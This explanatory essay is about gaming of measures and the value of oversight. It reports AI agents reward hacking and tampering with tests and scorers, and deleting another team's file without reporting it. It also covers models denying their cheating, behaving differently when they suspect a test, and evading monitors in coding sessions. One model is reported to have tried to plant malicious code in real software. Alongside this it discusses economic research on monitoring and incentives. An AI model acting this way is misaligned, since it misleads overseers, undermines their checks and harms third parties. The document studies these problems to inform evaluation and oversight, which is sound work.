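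The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current models in December 2026. The reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results vary enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
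| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should not. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. This definition is somewhat broader than gaming, since an agent can cross a boundary without improving any measure.

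An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different conduct. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, and so would a model that cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario. The first would be safe to use for most jobs, while the second could cheat on any of them. The margins of error are also wide, running from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

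Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the tests harder to game, but outsiders cannot check whether the scenarios resemble real work. The tracker can't count cheating that its scoring misses, or show how a model behaves in situations the scenarios leave out. According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also pay it for private evaluations.

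Counts that rely on a monitor need particular care. Suppose a monitor catches a share *d* of the runs with cheating and wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones. If it flags a share *m* of all runs, the true cheating rate is

*c* = (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Suppose a monitor flags 10 per cent of runs and catches half of all cheating. If it never raises a false alarm, the true rate of cheating is 20 per cent, but if it wrongly flags 8 per cent of honest runs, the true rate is about 5 per cent. The share of runs flagged is therefore a lower bound on the rate of cheating only when false alarms are rare.

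AISI took this approach when it examined five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. It counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. AISI repeatedly refined its monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheats that people had already found. That test may overstate how well the monitor works, because the cheats people find are probably easier to spot. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

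*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one, so it does not rely on a monitor's judgement. This should give a more reliable count of the shortcuts used, but the count leaves out any that nobody thought to plant.

The tracker also shows some newer models cheating less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, down from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash is Google's cheaper and faster line, so this is not a like-for-like comparison. More capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, but the low rates for some of the strongest models of late 2026 suggest that cheating need not rise with ability.

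### Models that suspect a test

Falling rates are reassuring only if models behave the same way outside tests. AISI and Anthropic agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

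AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in one test. A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily act on it. Volkswagen's software changed the cars' behaviour whenever it detected a test, but a model may mention that a situation looks artificial and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

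Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its conduct. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how investigators checked the model's internal workings for signs that it treated the situation as a test. In 43 per cent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, a judge connected these signs to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

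Without that estimate, a test result is compatible with very different conduct in use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but in only 10 per cent of ordinary jobs:

| Misconduct when it suspects a test | Misconduct when it does not | Rate in tests | Rate in ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 1.8% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 19.2% | 2.9% |

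A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will look almost as good in testing as one that always behaves well. The evaluators could look separately at the runs with no sign of suspicion, but there would be only 40 of these in 1,000. If they found no misconduct in those 40, the true rate in such runs could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The model might also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without saying so.

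In the last row, the model misbehaves more in tests because it thinks nobody real will suffer. Evaluators should be slow to assume this explanation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by real people unconnected to the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

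Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can wrongly conclude that real people are simulated could do the same in ordinary use. Such reasoning may also mislead a monitor that reads it.

### Cheating and mistakes in ordinary use

Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tests. Zhang used an AI judge to review about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their ordinary work. Zhang looked for "overselling", where an agent made its work seem more complete or better checked than it was, and "monitor evasion", where it weakened review or monitoring without the user's permission. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

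In a public collection of sessions, Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent and severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent. In sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. The contrast shows that severe misconduct is not an inevitable part of using these agents, but it does not show what keeps the rate low, because the two groups may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents differently.

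A rate near 2 per cent still matters when agents do so much work. At the public collection's rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a week would have about 190 severe cases of monitor evasion each week.

Many other failures look like gaming but are not. An agent that misreads an instruction may write code that passes the visible tests and fails the withheld ones. An agent may also rewrite files nobody asked it to touch, which is wrong but does not necessarily improve its score on any measure.

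Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users, which give some idea of how common different kinds of misbehaviour are. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness, 6.0 per cent as reward hacking and 1.2 per cent as tampering with tests, and some complaints had several labels. But nobody verified the complaints, and users can complain only about what they notice. They are more likely to notice that an agent has deleted a folder than that a program passes its tests without working properly, so the true share of gaming is probably higher.

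## What more observation repairs and what it costs

Satellites, road tests and withheld software tests all exposed conduct that the original measure had missed. Economic theory supports letting overseers see more, up to a point, but it also describes cases where seeing more does harm and others where the overseer would do better to lower the stakes.

### The informativeness principle

Holmström and the economist Steven Shavell each proved the main result in favour of observation, the *informativeness principle*, in 1979. It holds that a second signal improves the best possible contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, given the first signal.

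In the simplest version, an agent chooses high or low effort and the employer sees a result *x*. Write f_H(*x*) for the probability of that result under high effort and f_L(*x*) for its probability under low effort. The best contract pays *s*(*x*), where

1 / u′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(*x*) / f_H(*x*)].

Here u′ is how much the agent values one more unit of money, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay is therefore lower when the result points more strongly to low effort. If the employer also sees a signal *y*, she uses the joint probabilities of *x* and *y* in the same formula, so *y* affects pay only if it changes the ratio.

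At the parcel depot, *y* might be a customer complaint. Suppose a complaint follows 40 per cent of careless shifts and 20 per cent of careful ones. The ratio is then 2 after a complaint and 0.75 otherwise. With λ = 100, μ = 20 and a worker whose u′(*s*) is 1/*s*, the formula gives pay of 80 after a complaint and 105 without one. The signal is worth using even though it is mostly noise and a careful worker still gets a complaint on about one shift in five.

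A signal can be closely related to the outcome and still be useless to the overseer. If a householder's precautions affect whether burglars get in but not how much they take, an insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and ignore the size of the loss. Signals the agent has no control over can also help. If every worker's count drops on the same day, the conveyor was probably slow, and the supervisor can allow for that.

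The principle assumes that the agent is risk-averse, that both sides know how effort affects the signals, and that the employer can commit in advance to a contract that uses them. It also assumes only one kind of effort. With several tasks, paying workers based on how they compare with their colleagues can discourage them from helping one another. Even when the principle holds, it shows only that a signal has some value, which may be less than the cost of collecting it. For example, an air monitor costs about $22,000 a year, even if no one was gaming the old one.

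### Watching decisions instead of results

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) drops the assumption that the overseer can pay the agent based on results. The agent is an expert who wants to be seen as competent, and the overseer can only form an opinion of him and decide whether to keep him.

For example, suppose a fund manager must either buy a share or bet against it, and the share is equally likely to rise or fall. Half of all managers are good. A good manager always recognises a share that is about to rise, but can only guess about one that is about to fall. A bad manager guesses every time. Nobody, including the manager, knows which kind he is.

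If investors see only whether he made money, his best plan is to follow his own judgement, which is right five times in eight. A profit raises their estimate of the chance that he is good from 50 to 60 per cent, and a loss lowers it to 33 per cent.

Now suppose they also see what he did. If they expect him to follow his judgement, they will estimate the chance that he is good as follows:

| | The share rose | The share fell |
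| --- | --- | --- |
| He bought it | 67% | 50% |
| He bet against it | 0% | 50% |

Buying never makes him look worse than betting against the share, and it sometimes makes him look much better. So he buys every time, whatever he thinks. The investors are now right only half the time, and they learn nothing about his ability because good and bad managers act alike.

The result holds only if ability shows mainly in one kind of case. If good managers mistakenly bought at most a quarter of the falling shares, instead of half, they could safely follow their own judgement while investors watched, and their trades would help investors identify them. Prat also shows that fear of a visible failure discourages conformity, so an overseer who is more likely to see results can more safely watch decisions too. He recommends disclosing decisions no earlier than their consequences, and notes that more than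 30 countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are deliberating.

His evidence from finance is suggestive at best. In one comparison, American pension funds, whose sponsors discuss strategy with the fund managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

The argument is also a poor defence for the depot worker, because everyone knows what careful handling looks like, and a worker who conforms to it is doing what the supervisor wants. Conformity does harm when the job requires judgement that the overseer lacks.

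### Production lines behind a curtain

Observation can make even routine work worse, as a 2009 field experiment showed at a Chinese factory with about 65,000 employees. The factory floor was open so that managers could see every line. A researcher had earlier placed three students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers, without telling the line leaders. Their colleagues taught them faster ways of working, then told them not to use these when a manager was near. In one job, workers scanned bar-code stickers while they were still on the roll, instead of sticking each one on before scanning it. The board at the front of one line showed exactly 240 units an hour because the man who filled it in wrote down the target.

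The researcher returned with a plan to make the lines more visible. But a worker remarked that they would get far more done with curtains all the way round, so he tried that instead. He chose two lines at random and curtained them off for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, which made four curtained groups and 28 uncurtained ones. Defect-free output per hour changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
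| --- | --- | --- |
| Curtained lines | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output rose by about 25 units, or 11.5 per cent, relative to the other lines, though a more detailed analysis of hourly figures found a gain nearer 7 per cent. Workers attributed the gain about equally to fixing small problems as they arose, trying out ideas before having to justify them, and being interrupted less. Feeling special is unlikely to explain it, because the night shift improved more than the day shift despite believing that the curtains were there for the day shift.

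The experiment was small, with four groups on two lines. The workers also earned a flat wage, and what they hid was mostly useful. A depot worker on a bonus might use the same curtain to hide throwing parcels. And although managers could no longer see how people worked, computers still recorded output and defects. So the experiment is good evidence against close supervision where results are well measured, but it is not a reason to reduce supervision where results are hidden.

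### Control as a sign of distrust

Workers may also resent being controlled. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a laboratory game. One player, the agent, had 120 units of money and decided how many to give to the other, the principal, who received two units for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum. Most agents gave less when the principal did so, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

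The effect on her earnings depended on the size of the minimum. A small example can explain why weak control can be worse than either strong control or none. Suppose that with no minimum, six of ten agents would give 30 units and four would give nothing, an average of 18. A minimum of 10 makes the four give 10, but if it also annoys the six into giving only 15, the average drops to 13. A minimum of 20 keeps the average at 20 or more, however annoyed the agents are.

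Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, as FORRT's online atlas of replications records in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a note with the same main title as the original paper, reported failing to replicate the version with a medium-sized minimum. In 2012 Ziegelmeyer and others ran four more repetitions and largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, though they were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control.

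Evidence from outside the laboratory is divided too. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, by Landry, Lange and colleagues, used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for hidden costs of control. But an experiment with 693 workers on Amazon's online job market did find them. Workers were paid a flat dollar to transcribe details from 20 pictures, and some were told that they would lose the dollar if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable. Their performance was 5.5 per cent lower than that of the others, and 20.5 per cent lower on the hardest third of the pictures. The researchers deliberately chose a rule that a lazy worker could get round by typing nonsense, so the experiment measures the harm control can do without the benefit that a better rule would bring.

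Electronic monitoring at work is closer to observation than a minimum is, and studies of it find modest effects. Lazar (2022), a meta-analysis of 70 samples, found that monitoring went with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11). These correlations account for about 1 per cent of the variation between workers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance, and that workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive. An employer who has a specific reason to monitor her staff, and tells them what it is, will probably cause little resentment.

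### Investors who are not fooled

Instead of observing more, an overseer could discount the measure. The supervisor in the first section did this and underpaid her careful workers. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that discounting can fail even when the discount is exactly right.

His paper, *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, concerns managers who raise this year's earnings at the expense of later ones, for instance by putting off maintenance. Investors see the earnings but not how the manager produced them. With illustrative numbers, the argument runs as follows:

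1. A company would earn $100 million this year if its manager did nothing unusual. He can add *b* million, but this costs the company *b* + *b*²/20 million later, so *b*²/20 million is wasted.
2. Each extra million of reported earnings adds a million to the company's market value. The manager cares as much about a dollar of market value today as about a dollar of long-run value.
3. He therefore keeps adding to earnings until the next million would waste a million. That happens at *b* = 10, where the total waste is $5 million.
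4. Investors can work this out as well as he can. When he reports $110 million, they subtract 10 and correctly conclude that the company would normally have earned 100.
5. If he reported an honest $100 million, they would still subtract 10, because they can't see that he has stopped. The market value would fall by $10 million and he would save only $5 million of waste, so he carries on.

Every company in this position wastes $5 million, even though the inflated earnings deceive nobody. The managers would all be better off if none of them inflated earnings, but none can prove that he has stopped.

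The ideal rater described by Lang and colleagues avoids this problem because her beliefs change whenever the policy does, so an honest policy gets credit for its honesty. Stein's investors know what managers usually do, but a manager who behaves differently cannot change their beliefs.

Discounting works better when inflating the measure does no damage. If every manager merely wrote a number 10 per cent too high, investors could divide by 1.1 and no harm would follow. Discounting works badly when the agent has to damage something to inflate the figure, as with skipped maintenance.

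### Re-examining a random sample

An overseer who wants to discount also has to know by how much. She can find out by checking a random sample of reported cases in full.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 reported cases. It re-examines 40 and finds that 6 were overstated. The best estimate of the overstatement rate is 6/40, or 15 per cent. A standard 95 per cent interval for a sample of *n* cases with an observed rate *p* is

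(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The interval here runs from about 7 to 29 per cent, so somewhere between 70 and 290 of the 1,000 reports are probably overstated. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that overstatement is rare. Re-examining 160 cases and finding the same rate would narrow the interval to about 10 to 21 per cent. The overseer can also use the sample to correct the average of all 1,000 reports. If the six overstated reports were too high by an average of 20 points, the overall average is probably about 3 points too high.

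The agency must draw its sample of cases after the reports are final, without the agent's involvement. Phar-Mor's auditors checked stock in four stores, but the company knew which four, so the findings applied only to those stores.

Even a perfect sample can't show what the re-examination doesn't cover. If the agent handled 1,300 cases and reported only the best 1,000, all 40 re-examined reports could be accurate while the overall picture was badly wrong. If the second examiner works from the same paperwork as the first, both will accept a false document as true. If both examine only waiting times, neither will notice that a patient has gone blind waiting for a follow-up appointment.

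The check also becomes a target, like the first measure, once anyone's pay depends on it. Suppose the depot supervisor has an assistant open 40 parcels a day and bases the bonus on how many are intact. Workers now have a reason to find out how the assistant picks parcels, to put the damage where he doesn't look, or to befriend him. If the supervisor attaches no reward to the check, nobody has a reason to game it, but it won't deter anyone either.

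She can get some of both benefits by rewarding agreement between the two measures instead of a high score on the second, as in the Gujarat experiment. An accurate bad reading then earns as much as an accurate good one. She could also have someone else do a few re-examinations that don't affect pay, to test whether the rewarded checks are still being done honestly.

### Asking the party that saw everything

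Someone usually knows what happened. The worker knows which parcels he threw, and an AI system may have information about its own actions that no camera records. If the overseer could get honest answers from them, she would not need to observe more.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this possibility in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves while the owner watches through a camera. The system predicts each plan's outcome and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to her. Such a plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system could represent the theft internally, since it has to predict what will happen in the vault, but the video would still show a diamond.

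The owner therefore trains a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that reads those internal calculations and answers "Is the diamond still there?" She trains it on cases where she is confident of the answer.

An honest reporter answers according to what happened. Another possible reporter works out what the owner would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In every training case where her belief is correct, the two give the same answer and earn the same score, so the scores don't distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the video has given her a false belief, which is when she needs the reporter.

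Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If the owner labels 1,000 cases and mislabels 10 because the camera footage misled her, the reporter that repeats her beliefs matches all 1,000 labels and the honest one matches only 990, so training favours the reporter that repeats her beliefs.

The three researchers proposed several ways to favour honesty and looked for a case where each would fail. For example, the owner could reward reporters that compute their answers quickly, since looking up a fact should take less work than simulating a person who watches a video. But if the system describes the world in terms very different from ours, translating its description might take more work than the simulation.

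They deliberately required a method to work even in the worst case anyone could plausibly describe. Real systems may be easier to handle. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked inside language models for a signal that behaves like truth, giving opposite values to a statement and its negation. Their method needed no human labels, so it could not pick up labelers' mistaken beliefs from them. But other signals behave that way too. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt included a character's opinion, the method could pick out the opinion instead of the truth, which is close to the original problem.

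Alex Mallen and colleagues had better results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the right answer from the models' internal workings. Their best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those they had used to develop it. So a model can still represent the truth in a readable form while giving a different answer. But the researchers knew the right answers and had created the dishonesty themselves, and an owner whose camera shows a false picture has neither advantage.

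Asking a model whether it cheated is not yet a substitute for any of this, because most of the models that AISI caught cheating in July 2026 would not admit it. A reporter is more useful as one of several second measures, which the owner can test by staging a few thefts herself.

### Weaker incentives

If the overseer can't practically observe more, she can give the agent less reason to exploit what she can't see. Holmström illustrates this with a measure that counts two activities equally, although only one has value to the employer and the other is manipulation.

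Suppose real work *e* costs the agent *e*²/2 and manipulation *m* costs him *km*²/2, where *k* is how difficult or distasteful he finds it. With a bonus of α for each unit of the measure, he chooses *e* = α and *m* = α/*k*. The employer has to compensate him for both, so the net value is

α − α²/2 − α²/(2*k*),

which is highest when α = *k*/(1 + *k*).

| | Bonus | Real work | Manipulation | Net value |
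| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation is easy (k = 1), full bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulation is easy, best bonus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Manipulation is hard (k = 4), full bonus | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Manipulation is hard, best bonus | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When manipulation is easy, a full bonus produces no net value, and the employer does best by halving it. If closer observation makes manipulation four times as costly, she can raise the bonus from 0.5 to 0.8, which increases the net value from 0.25 to 0.4. Observation is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 0.15. Above that price, she does better with the half bonus and no extra observation.

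This calculation leaves out the damage when a scheme comes to light, which can far exceed the sums involved. The false accounts at Wells Fargo earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation the greatest harm by far.

Changing the shape of a reward can help, as can changing its size. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target has a reason to delay sales until the next month once she has reached the target or has no hope of reaching it. If every sale earns the same commission, she gains nothing by moving them. Manheim suggests using a measure as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise, because this limits the pressure on it. This conflicts with the case for a steady rate, because a minimum standard also creates a threshold, like the legal limit that so many of Gujarat's reported readings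 fell just below. A minimum standard makes sense when people are likely to chase extreme scores, and a steady rate when they are likely to crowd around a threshold.

Weaker incentives compare with secrecy and randomisation as follows:

| Remedy | What the agent loses | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the measure secret | Knowledge of what counts | It seems unfair, and honest agents lose guidance too |
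| Check cases at random | Knowledge of which cases count | It deters only if the penalty is large enough |
| Choose the measure afterwards | A fixed target | It lets the overseer play favourites |
| Weaken the incentive | The reason to game | Some agents will do less real work |

Manheim points out that secrecy can still motivate people who understand the goal, because they will work on whatever they think the overseer is likely to value. But in *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from coding agents made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, although it nearly ended their cheating. Public bodies may also be legally required to disclose how they judge people.

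Whether to weaken the incentive depends mostly on what the agent would do without it. Teachers and builders generally do a reasonable job on a fixed wage, and much of what makes their work good is hard to measure at any price. A polluting factory is not inclined to clean up on its own. Lowering its fines would weaken its reason to cut pollution as well as its reason to falsify readings, so the regulator needs better readings. AI developers can weaken the incentive by ending training before a model has drifted far from its starting point, which makes sense when they can't independently check whether a rising score still reflects rising quality.

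Dropping a bonus may not remove the pressure, because people also work for promotion and to impress their superiors. Holmström notes that changing the accounting system alone can greatly affect employees' behavior. Firms therefore also use other tools, such as forbidding outside work, or giving the easily measured tasks to one employee with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones.

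Lower stakes can improve what an overseer sees. As a 23-year-old mathematician at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, Holmström had to collect data from its factories for a giant model that would guide investment. The managers wanted to know which numbers would get their factories the most money, and the data came in slowly and looked unreliable. He persuaded the company to give up on the model and instead built small ones to help individual factories with their own planning, which worked better. He would show the managers what a model recommended and why, and they could tell him what it had left out.
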